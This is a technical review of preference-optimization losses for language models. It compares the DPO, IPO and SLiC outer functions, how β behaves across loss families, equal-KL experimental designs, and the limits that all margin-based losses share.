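# Which part of a preference-optimization loss matters: unified loss families and the experiments that test them

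## Preference losses and what makes a loss family testable

Preference optimization is a stage in training large language models that usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected by a human or another model. Training on many such pairs shifts the model towards the kind of response that the judges chose. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with one loss, DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs directly.

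Dozens of DPO variants followed, along with several attempts to write them all as members of one family. These losses are still in use. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from his course on post-training, lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among models trained with DPO or a mixture that contains it. Lambert also holds that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Checking a claim like that takes experiments that change only one part of the loss, which is hard because the parts are interdependent.

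### From reward to margin

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x. Write π_ref for the reference policy, a frozen model, usually the one from which preference training starts. ("Policy" here just means a model regarded as a source of responses.) RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the model's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the model could wander off to responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few that score well.

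DPO rests on the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's responses, of log(π/π_ref). So the whole objective is an average of r − β log(π/π_ref), and maximizing it is the same as minimizing the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. It does not sum to 1, but dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), turns it into a proper distribution. The quantity to minimize is then a KL divergence from π to that distribution, minus log Z(x), on which π has no influence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

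π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Call the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻, subtract one reward from the other, and it cancels:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β · ρ, with ρ = log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

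A response's score is its log-ratio, and the margin ρ is the difference between the two responses' scores. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a margin of 1 when β is 1 and 10 when β is 0.1, so a small β lets the model move far from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues relate reward differences to the judges' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Substituting βρ for the reward difference and taking the negative log-probability of the recorded choice gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βρ), which equals log(1 + e^(−βρ)).

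Only that last step used Bradley–Terry. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), point out that reward learning is a classification problem, in which the task is to predict which of two responses the judge chose, and that statistics has a long list of convex functions for such problems. Any of them can serve as the outer function f in a loss f(βρ). Three of the choices correspond to methods that already existed:

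- DPO, the logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−βρ))
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), the hinge loss: max(0, 1 − βρ)
- IPO (identity preference optimization), the squared loss: (βρ − 1)²

Tang and colleagues note that the original SLiC also contains a supervised term, which they leave out, so the hinge in this family is only part of the published method. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They derived it differently and wrote it in a different notation, and the difference in notation matters a good deal.

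### What the outer function does to an update

By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss in this family with respect to the model's parameters is

∇ f(βρ) = β · f′(βρ) · ∇ρ

and, because the reference policy is frozen, ∇ρ is the gradient of log π(y⁺|x) minus the gradient of log π(y⁻|x). The outer function appears nowhere in ∇ρ. It contributes a single number per pair, β f′(βρ), which is the gradient weight. Swapping the logistic loss for the hinge cannot make one pair's update point somewhere new; it can lengthen the update, shorten it, cancel it or reverse it. What does change is how much each pair counts in the sum over a batch.

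The losses weight pairs differently, as the table shows for three pairs with β = 1 and margins of 0, 0.5 and 5. Each entry is the slope of the loss with its sign flipped, −f′(ρ), so training widens the margin when the entry is positive and narrows it when the entry is negative.

| Outer function | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
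| Squared, (ρ − 1)² (IPO) | 2 | 1 | −8 |

The logistic loss gives the third pair a small weight that never reaches zero. The hinge loss gives a pair full weight until its margin reaches 1 and none afterwards. The squared loss pushes the third pair's margin down, four times as strongly as it pushes a new pair's margin up. Differences in overall size between the rows matter less because changing the learning rate can offset them, but it cannot reproduce how the weights vary along a row.

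When training starts from the reference policy, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight and the first update has the same direction under all of these losses. The directions can differ only once the margins have spread. If a run is so short, or its updates so small, that most margins stay near zero, it will show no effect of the outer function, even if one would have appeared later in training.

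DPO weights each pair's gradient by β · σ(−βρ), which is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weight matters in the extreme case. When they removed it, so that every pair had equal weight throughout training, the model's text could degenerate. Removing the weight makes f linear, which is equivalent to a hinge loss without the point where the gradient becomes zero.

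Every loss in the family also depends only on the margin, regardless of which response's log-probability changed. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 7, the margin is 5. It would also be 5 if the chosen response had gained 5 and the rejected one had not changed, so every f assigns the two cases the same loss. A fall in the chosen response's probability while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement. Lambert shows it in a DPO run on a small Olmo model.

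### What a loss can vary

The outer function is one of six components that published losses change.

- The outer function f: logistic, hinge, squared, or another curve from the statistics of classification.
- The coefficient β, which scales the margin inside f.
- The score. DPO uses the log-ratio to the reference policy. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token and drops the reference policy. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) uses the log-odds of the response under the trained model alone.
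- The target margin, an amount by which the chosen response has to lead. It can be one constant for all pairs, as in SimPO, or it can grow with the strength of each preference, as in offset DPO.
- Pairwise or pointwise form. A pairwise loss depends only on the margin, while a pointwise loss such as KTO scores each response on its own and needs only a label of good or bad.
- An added SFT term, which raises the probability of the chosen response directly. ORPO and the original SLiC have one.

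The components in the list are not quite independent, so an experimenter who edits one symbol in the loss may well change two of them. A constant target margin γ in the logistic loss, f(βρ − γ), is equivalent to shifting the curve f sideways. In the squared loss, β sets both the target margin and the scale. Averaging log-probability over the tokens of a 200-token response makes its score 200 times smaller than the sum, so a β that suited the sum no longer suits the average.

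### When a family is a hypothesis

Writing DPO, IPO and SLiC as three choices of f is by itself only a change of notation. Any convex function that slopes downward at zero fits the scheme, and no training run could show the scheme to be wrong. A family becomes a testable hypothesis when it rules out a result that an experiment could produce.

The form f(βρ) rules out some patterns of preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that differences of scores must sum to zero around any three responses. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so a model built on score differences has to predict odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. If the judges in fact prefer A to C only 75% of the time, no assignment of scores fits all three rates, even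 though the ranking is consistent. A cycle, in which C beats A, fits even worse. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can reduce other sources of error but not this one. Every loss built on score differences shares this restriction, so it gives no reason by itself to prefer one outer function over another.

Azar and colleagues predict a testable difference between two members of the family. Suppose there are two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and judges always prefer the same one. DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO ends with all the probability on the preferred response, whatever the value of β. Their squared loss has its minimum at a margin of 1/(2β), so the preferred response ends with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 for β = 0.1, 0.62 for β = 1, and 0.51 for β = 10. Training with different values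 of β could have contradicted either prediction. In toy problems with three responses and 18,000 training steps, they found the pattern they had predicted. They also concede that early stopping would keep DPO from going as far, so the two losses may differ much less in a language model that trains briefly.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, January 2026) goes further and calls its taxonomy of preference methods "predictive". The survey sorts methods by their preference model, their form of regularization, and whether their data come from a fixed set or from the model as it trains. It calls this taxonomy ΨPO, a name taken from Azar and colleagues. The original ΨPO objective applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to the probability that judges prefer one response to another. Setting Ψ to the log-odds gives DPO if the Bradley–Terry model holds, and setting it to the identity gives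 IPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) keeps that definition. Raheja and Pochhi instead apply a convex Ψ to βρ, which is the same as the GPO family. They also count KTO and ORPO as special cases, although KTO's loss has no margin and ORPO's has an extra SFT term. Stretching the taxonomy to include such losses means it excludes less.

Their predictions about particular failures have a simpler problem. In the introduction, they attribute mode collapse, a loss of variety in the model's responses, to KL penalties that are too strong, but in their table of failures they attribute it to weak regularization and propose a stronger penalty. A sweep would confirm the table if variety shrank at low β and the introduction if it shrank at high β, so no sweep can count against them until they drop one of the two explanations. The theorem they cite supports the table, since without any KL term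 the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response.

Raheja and Pochhi also give two causes for likelihood displacement, and these at least make different predictions. In their introduction, the cause is the limits of a fixed dataset, so changing the outer function on the same dataset should leave the displacement in place. In their table, the cause is an asymmetry in DPO's gradient, so switching to IPO should reduce the displacement. But the asymmetry they describe does not exist. They write that the loss responds more strongly to the rejected response's log-probability than to the chosen one's, but by the gradient identity the two derivatives are equal in size and opposite in sign for both DPO and IPO. Their inequality does hold for derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves, because each derivative then gains a factor of one over the probability.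 IPO has the same factor, however, so this gives no reason to expect that IPO would help.

The clearest limit the survey places on these losses concerns coverage, the extent to which the training responses include those a policy might produce. According to a theorem that Raheja and Pochhi take from earlier work, losses trained on a fixed dataset are guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the data cover every policy's responses. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, needs coverage only of the optimal policy's responses. On data with this narrower coverage, no choice of outer function should therefore reliably close the gap to PPO. Experiments could gradually build a case against this prediction, but DPO doing well on one narrow dataset would not refute the theorem, which concerns only guarantees.

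The survey's results cannot settle such questions. For models built on Llama-3-8B, its table reports length-controlled win rates of 25.1% for DPO, 24.8% for IPO and 23.6% for KTO. A length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins according to an automatic judge, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table gives only one score per method and does not list β, so we cannot tell whether the 0.3-point gap between DPO and IPO comes from the outer function or the settings.

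### Why β does not carry over between losses

IPO exists in several versions, and β means different things in them. In GPO, the loss is (βρ − 1)², which has its minimum at ρ = 1/β. Azar and colleagues, who write τ for β, use every pair in both orders. The target is 1/β for the chosen response over the rejected one and 0 for the reverse, so the sum of the two squares has its minimum halfway between, at 1/(2β). Their published loss multiplies the square by β. Lambert and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) omit that factor, while the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) moves β inside the square.

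| IPO as written | Source | Target margin | Downward slope at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (βρ − 1)² | Tang and colleagues; Raheja and Pochhi | 10 | 0.2 |
| β(ρ − 1/(2β))² | Azar and colleagues | 5 | 1 |
| (ρ − 1/(2β))² | Lambert | 5 | 10 |
| (βρ − 1/2)² | *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* | 5 | 0.1 |

Targets of 5 and 10 are far apart because margins are logarithms. A margin of 5 multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 150 relative to the reference policy, and a margin of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. The target can also determine which response the trained model prefers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes IPO as a regression in which the model's log-ratio should end a constant distance above the reference policy's. If the reference policy favours the rejected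 response by 7 in log-probability, a model that exactly meets a target of 5 still favours it by 2, while one that exactly meets a target of 10 favours the chosen response by 3.

The slopes in the last column differ by a factor of up to 100. Optimizers such as Adam normalize the size of their steps, which cancels much of the effect of a constant factor. If the loss also includes an SFT term, however, the factor changes the relative weight of the SFT and preference terms by up to 100 times, and normalizing the steps cannot correct that.

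Even with consistent notation, the same β has different effects under different outer functions f. Suppose β is 0.1 and a pair's margin has reached 5. Under the logistic loss, the pair retains about three quarters of its initial weight and has no target margin at which to stop. Under the hinge, it keeps its full weight up to a margin of 10. Under Azar and colleagues' IPO, it has already reached its target and has zero weight. Tang and colleagues conclude that β has to be chosen for each loss, because the logistic loss needs a higher β than the squared loss or the hinge to stay equally close to the reference policy. A comparison that uses β = 0.1 for every loss in order to be fair therefore varies the strength of regularization along with the shape of f, and its result can't be attributed to either one alone.

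### Two fair designs

One remedy is to train each loss over a range of β, preferably varying the learning rate and length of training too, and compare the best runs. This suits someone who wants the best model and has enough compute for the search. The range must extend past the peak on both sides, which for IPO means choosing it by target margin instead of copying the β values used for DPO. Each loss must also get the same search effort, since the best of twelve noisy runs will tend to beat the best of three even when the losses are identical. Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test shows how uneven tuning can bias a comparison. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature, but the researchers had not meaningfully tuned DPO's β, so the true gap could be wider.

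The other remedy is to compare losses at equal KL divergence. The experimenter varies β only to produce models at different distances from the reference policy, measures each model's KL divergence on its own samples, plots performance against it, and checks whether one loss's curve lies above another's. Rafailov and colleagues did this early on, using a task where GPT-2-large continued film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They made 22 runs in all, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO and KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO, and evaluated every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Tang and colleagues later applied the same design to the outer functions.

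Comparing losses at equal KL is more informative for theory than comparing their tuned peaks. If two losses trace the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, switching between them does no more than changing β or the training length would, and the shape of f adds nothing that this measurement detects. If the curves separate, the shape has an effect that changing β could not produce. Peak tuning can miss this effect because two losses may reach equally good peaks at quite different distances from the reference policy. However, the equal-KL design reduces a change in an entire distribution to one number. Two models can have the same divergence when one has lengthened its answers and the other has changed their content, and the curve does not distinguish these changes.

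## Swapping the outer function: logistic, squared and hinge losses compared

The outer function f is the easiest part of a preference loss to replace, since the data, the score and the reference policy can stay the same. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with six choices of f, swept β for each, and compared the resulting models at equal KL divergence. They also gave two theoretical arguments about the effect of f, both of which imply that the squared loss keeps a model closer to the reference policy than the logistic loss does at the same β. The two arguments lead to different predictions for the exponential and hinge losses, so the sweep can help decide between them.

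### Six losses from classification

Besides the losses of DPO, SLiC and IPO, Tang and colleagues tested three that had no counterpart in preference optimization. The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The truncated squared loss equals the squared loss until it reaches its minimum of zero, then stays at zero. The Savage loss comes from research on classifiers that tolerate outliers.

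In the table, z stands for βρ. The curvature ratio is |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which Tang and colleagues use to compare the losses near the reference policy. The last two columns give a pair's gradient weight as a multiple of its weight at z = 0. A negative entry means training narrows the margin.

| Loss | f(z) | Curvature ratio | Weight at z = −2 | Weight at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1/2 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
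| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 1/2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 1 | 7.39 | 0.14 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues describe all six losses as convex and require f to be convex and to slope downwards at zero. Its values lie between 0 and 1, whereas a non-constant convex function on the whole line must grow without limit in at least one direction. Its second derivative is negative wherever z is below −log 2 (about −0.69). Below that point, the Savage loss gives a pair less weight as the model misranks it more badly, which a convex f never does. This is why the table shows a weight of 0.74 at z = −2.

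Tang and colleagues take from the classification literature a guarantee that requires convexity. If f is convex, continuously differentiable and downward-sloping at zero, then minimizing the loss over a sufficiently flexible preference model makes the model favour whichever response most judges prefer. The Savage loss is not convex, and the hinge loss is not continuously differentiable because it has a kink at z = 1. Minimizing either one directly still gives the majority's choice, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The Savage loss also performed about as well as the others in the experiments, which is some evidence that a preference loss does not need to be convex to work.

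### Curvature at zero, and the tail

Since every margin starts at zero, it makes sense to approximate f by a parabola around that point:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βρ + ½ f″(0) · β²ρ²

Since f′(0) is negative, the linear term falls as the margin grows, and minimizing it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The quadratic term grows with the margin in either direction and is smallest at zero. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the linear term as preference optimization and the quadratic term as regularization. Completing the square turns the sum into a constant plus a multiple of

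(β′ρ − 1)², with β′ = β · |f″(0)/f′(0)|

Near the reference policy, any smooth loss with some curvature behaves like IPO with a rescaled β. The logistic loss has f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is 1/2, and DPO at β = 0.2 should behave like the squared loss at β = 0.1.

The approximation is accurate only near z = 0. For the logistic loss, the quadratic approximation reaches its minimum at z = 2, where the true loss still gives a pair 24% of its initial weight. The approximation therefore fails before its penalty can stop the margin from growing. The hinge loss is linear around zero, so its quadratic term vanishes and the approximation contains no regularization, whereas the true hinge loss stops increasing the margin at z = 1. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not suit SLiC.

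Their other argument concerns the slope of f at large positive margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses never stop widening the margin. The hinge and truncated squared losses stop at z = 1, and the squared loss pushes larger margins back down. By this argument, the hinge and the two squared losses regularize more strongly at any given β.

Tang and colleagues illustrated the difference with the three-response problem that Azar and colleagues had used against DPO. The data contain the three possible pairs, each pair always has the same winner, and the reference policy gives each response equal probability. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses drove the policy to the single best response, while the other three losses kept it closer to the reference policy. Tang and colleagues add that judges of real text are almost never unanimous, and that the logistic group is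 reasonably well behaved when judges disagree.

The two arguments lead to three predictions:

- Every f gives the same curve of quality against KL divergence, because changing f amounts to rescaling β.
- The β that gives the best model differs between losses, and is higher for the logistic loss than for the squared loss.
- At equal β, the squared losses end at a smaller KL divergence than the logistic loss.

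The curvature argument supports the first prediction only for models near the reference policy. Farther from it, the losses have different shapes, and the theory does not imply that their curves will coincide.

### The quadratic penalty is not a KL penalty

RLHF penalizes KL divergence, while these losses contain, at best, a penalty on squared margins. The two penalties are closely related when the responses come from the model in training. Differentiating ½ρ² for two independent samples from the model, with the samples held fixed, gives four products, each of a log-ratio and the gradient of a log-probability. Two of them combine one response's log-ratio with the other's gradient, and these average to zero because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. The other two add up to a multiple of the gradient of the KL divergence, so in this setting lowering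 the squared margins is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence.

The squared and KL penalties are no longer equivalent on a fixed dataset, because its responses don't come from the policy being trained. Tang and colleagues built a small example where the policy is a three-bump curve that can only slide left or right. Both penalties are smallest at the curve's starting position, but the squared penalty also has other low points far from it, where a policy following that penalty's gradient could get stuck with a large KL divergence.

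Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, compared the gradient directions of the squared penalty and the KL divergence on a problem with four possible responses, with β ranging from 0.05 to 1. At high β, where the policy stays near the reference, the directions almost coincided. At low β, their similarity dropped quickly and could turn negative, in which case a step that reduces the squared penalty increases the KL divergence. Their derivation shows one reason. On responses sampled from the reference policy, the squared penalty's gradient includes a part that lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and this part strengthens as the model moves away from the reference. The probability has to go to responses outside the data, which no judge has compared.

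Their remedy keeps f unchanged and multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference policy's, for both responses. It caps the product so that extreme values don't dominate. With this weighting, the dataset stands in for samples from the current model. Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimization with it, especially at low β. If they are right about the cause, DPO and IPO share a weakness that comes from where the responses come from, and changing the outer function will not remove it.

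In real summarization runs, Tang and colleagues found that the squared penalty and the KL divergence rose together at high β and became harder to relate at low β, as the toy problems suggest. All six losses showed a similar pattern, with slightly larger swings in KL under the logistic loss. They also describe the KL divergence as varying far more than the penalty, from about 0.3 to 32 compared with 0.03 to 3. However, both ranges span a factor of about 100, so the two vary by similar proportions.

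### The summarization sweep

To have a known standard of quality, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on a public dataset of summaries with human comparisons. They used this model both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the results, so the labels and the evaluation followed the same preferences. The models they trained on the relabelled pairs were far smaller. They give the size as 110 million parameters when describing this experiment, but elsewhere in the paper they give 700 million for the "large" models. Each run took 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, the judge compared the model's summaries for 256 training prompts with those of a fixed opponent, which had also been trained using the judge.

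For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The peaks had similar heights and came at similar KL divergences, which is consistent with the first prediction. The exponential loss did slightly better than the rest, but Tang and colleagues warn that this may be noise. A win rate near 50% over 256 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the sweep rules out a large advantage for any f, but not a small one.

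To find the best β for each loss, Tang and colleagues took the 90th percentile of the win rates reached during training at each value. The squared and truncated squared losses peaked near β = 1, and the others mostly near 10. This agrees with the second prediction. However, in their separate discussion of the logistic loss, they say that β of about 1 gave the best overall performance across training. Both statements can be true, because a 90th percentile and overall performance are different measures. Changing the measure moves the best β for the logistic loss as much as changing f moves it between losses, so the evidence for the prediction is less firm than it looks.

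The third prediction held at high β. The squared and truncated squared losses had the lowest median KL divergence during training, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses had the highest, and the hinge loss was in between. At low β the differences disappeared. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between the squared penalty and KL divergence in that range. A simpler explanation is that runs at β = 0.01 could hardly have shown an effect of f, because even a margin of 10 gives z = 0.1, where every loss still has at least 90% of its initial gradient weight.

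Tang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the original human labels. A prompted PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries from each trained model against those of the supervised starting model. Nearly all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peak win rates were similar. Head-to-head comparisons at β = 0.1 were also roughly even.

The shift in the best β is not visible in this second evaluation. A difference of up to tenfold could still exist within the range from 0.1 to 1, but the reported results do not separate the losses there. The range as a whole did move, and for the losses that had peaked near 10, the best β fell by at least a factor of ten when the labels, the judge and the opponent changed. On this evidence, a β tuned for one loss on one dataset may be no safer to reuse on a new dataset than with a new loss.

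### Which argument fits the results

The curvature ratio is 1 for the exponential loss and the two squared losses, and 1/2 for the logistic and Savage losses. In the experiment, however, the exponential loss resembled the logistic loss in both its best β and its KL divergence, as expected from the tail argument. The ratio also implies a twofold shift in β between the squared and logistic losses, but the sweep showed a tenfold shift. This second mismatch is weaker evidence against the ratio, because the β values that Tang and colleagues mention are all powers of ten, so a true twofold shift would appear as either no shift or a tenfold one.

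The hinge loss fits neither argument well. Its ratio is zero, so by the ratio argument it should regularize least and have the highest KL divergence. By the tail argument, it should behave like the squared loss. In the experiment, its KL divergence was in the middle and its best β was near 10, as in the logistic group. The tail argument is therefore more accurate for KL divergence, but each argument is wrong about the best β for one loss.

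A short calculation shows why each argument works for some losses. Suppose that a share p of judges prefer the first of two responses, and that the model can set this pair's margin freely. The average loss is p · f(z) + (1 − p) · f(−z). Minimizing it gives the value of z at which training settles:

| Share of judges, p | Logistic, Savage | Exponential | Squared, truncated squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
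| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 1 | 1 |

When the judges are almost evenly split, the exponential loss is minimized at about the same margin as the squared loss, and the logistic loss at about twice that margin, in line with the curvature ratio. When the judges are unanimous, the minimizing margin for both the exponential and logistic losses grows without limit, as in the tail argument. Preference datasets usually record one judgement per pair, so each pair taken alone looks unanimous. Training on many similar pairs in effect exposes the model to some disagreement, but the exponential loss's place in the experiment suggests that one-sided pairs dominated.

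The calculation may also explain why Tang and colleagues measured a middling KL divergence for the hinge loss. The hinge loss settles at the same z whether 55% or 95% of judges agree. It moves further than any other loss on contested pairs and stops well before the logistic loss on clear ones. A dataset containing both kinds of pair could well produce a middling divergence.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on larger models

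Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later tested three of the losses on larger models and with a different judge. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for 63 combinations in total. Every run used the same optimizer settings and made one pass through about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries for 256 held-out prompts with the ones in the dataset.

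Win rates again rose and then fell with KL divergence under all three losses. When β allowed the model to move far, the best checkpoint often came after a quarter of the data, and further training lowered the win rate while KL divergence kept rising. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a formula from earlier work on RLHF, which models quality as d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than this particular formula.

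DPO and SLiC performed similarly, which is a second piece of evidence against the tail argument, because that argument groups the hinge loss with the squared loss. Part of the reason may be that the hinge loss keeps pushing the margin up until it reaches 1/β, which is 20 at β = 0.05. IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same β, which confirms the third prediction, made by a different lab.

IPO also appeared less prone to over-optimization, and at 6.9B parameters it showed little or none. This could still fit the prediction of a common curve. If IPO stays at lower KL divergences over the same range of β, its runs may end before the part of the curve where quality falls. To show that the squared loss is itself better, IPO would have to win more often than DPO at the same high KL divergence, which would require IPO runs at lower β. Rafailov and colleagues do not separate the two explanations,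 but they do find a strong effect of model size. Under every loss, the 1B model moved furthest from the reference policy, began to over-optimize almost at once, and did clearly worse than the two larger models.

In their experiments with DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the model's scores ranked the pairs had much relation to the model's win rate. IPO's accuracy had a weak positive relation to win rate, but this disappeared within each model size. These results matter for every theory that starts from the minimum of the loss, because they suggest that we can infer little about the quality of the text from where f has its minimum or how close a run has come to it.

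*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) swept the same three named methods on Cohere's Command R models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, with six settings per method. The DPO and IPO runs lost quality when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities became too large, especially after 1,000 steps on the 7B model. This agrees with the hump in the other sweeps. The hinge runs cannot isolate the effect of f because they differ from the DPO and IPO runs in other ways too. Their hinge loss leaves the reference policy out of the margin, averages log-probabilities over tokens, and adds a term that keeps the chosen response's probability up. The six hinge settings vary the strength of that added term, whereas the DPO and IPO settings vary the coefficient on the margin.

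### Failures that no outer function can repair

Some weaknesses come from using margins, so every choice of f shares them. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the data contain only the first two and judges preferred each of them once. DPO's loss is lowest when the margin between these two is zero. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, a model can reach this minimum by giving each a probability of one half. It can also reach it by giving them equal, vanishing probabilities and producing the third response almost every time, although no judge has seen that response. The same holds for any convex f, because the loss on a balanced pair always has a minimum at a margin of zero.

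They tested whether training drifts in this direction with a small recurrent network that chose among sequences of three actions. The network learned from three demonstrations and then from a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently, as expected if the loss has many minima. A single preference pair exaggerates the problem, but even large preference datasets cover a tiny part of possible responses.

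Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove limits for a wider family, which they call quasi-convex preference optimization (QPO). Its losses have the form

ψ( μ[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − μ[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)], λ )

where λ plays the part of β. The function μ can be any increasing function in place of the logarithm. The function ψ has to be quasi-convex, which here means that it never turns back up on the way to its minimum or back down after it. With the logarithm for μ, this covers every loss in the GPO family. It also admits the Savage loss, which falls throughout, and so repairs the gap in GPO's stated condition. Hu and colleagues ask for a differentiable ψ, which would exclude the hinge, but their two impossibility proofs do not depend on it.

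Their first theorem concerns a reference policy that is already right for some prompts (the good ones) and wrong for others (the bad ones). The policy is right for a prompt if its odds of giving one response rather than another match the odds that people prefer that response. The theorem assumes one pair of responses per prompt, judges who are never unanimous, and at least one good and one bad prompt with the same preference rate. Under these assumptions, any QPO loss that improves the policy on the bad prompts must make it worse on some of the good ones.

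The proof follows from the form of the loss. For a pair on which judges split p to 1 − p, the average loss depends only on p and on how far the model has moved from the reference policy. It does not depend on whether the reference policy was right. Two prompts with the same p therefore get the same shift. Suppose that 75% of judges prefer one response, and that the reference policy produces it 75% of the time for one prompt and 50% of the time for another. The settling points for p = 0.75 at β = 1 give these probabilities for the preferred response after training:

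| Loss | Reference policy at 75% | Reference policy at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 90% | 75% |
| Squared (IPO) | 83% | 62% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 89% | 73% |

DPO corrects the bad prompt exactly but overshoots on the good one. IPO overshoots less on the good prompt but only partly corrects the bad one. Changing f or β changes the size of the shift, but both prompts still receive the same shift.

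Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. RLHF does not try to reproduce the judges' proportions. A model that gives the preferred response 90% of the time earns more reward than one that gives it 75% of the time, and it would also score higher on win rate. The theorem matters if the aim is to preserve the variety of human preferences, and it rules out the whole family for that purpose.

Hu and colleagues' other impossibility result concerns how the trained model changes with λ. They argue that as λ goes to zero, the model should ideally match human preferences and ignore the reference policy, and that it should return to the reference policy as λ grows. No QPO loss can do this, because the policy that minimizes it has the reference policy's odds multiplied by some factor. The result still depends on the reference policy if that factor is finite, while an infinite factor gives all the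 probability to one response and so fails to preserve the proportions in human preferences.

A weaker standard requires the model to end up with only the most preferred response as λ approaches zero. IPO meets this standard whether or not the judges are unanimous. DPO meets it only if they never are, because unanimous data lead to the unlimited margin that Azar and colleagues described.

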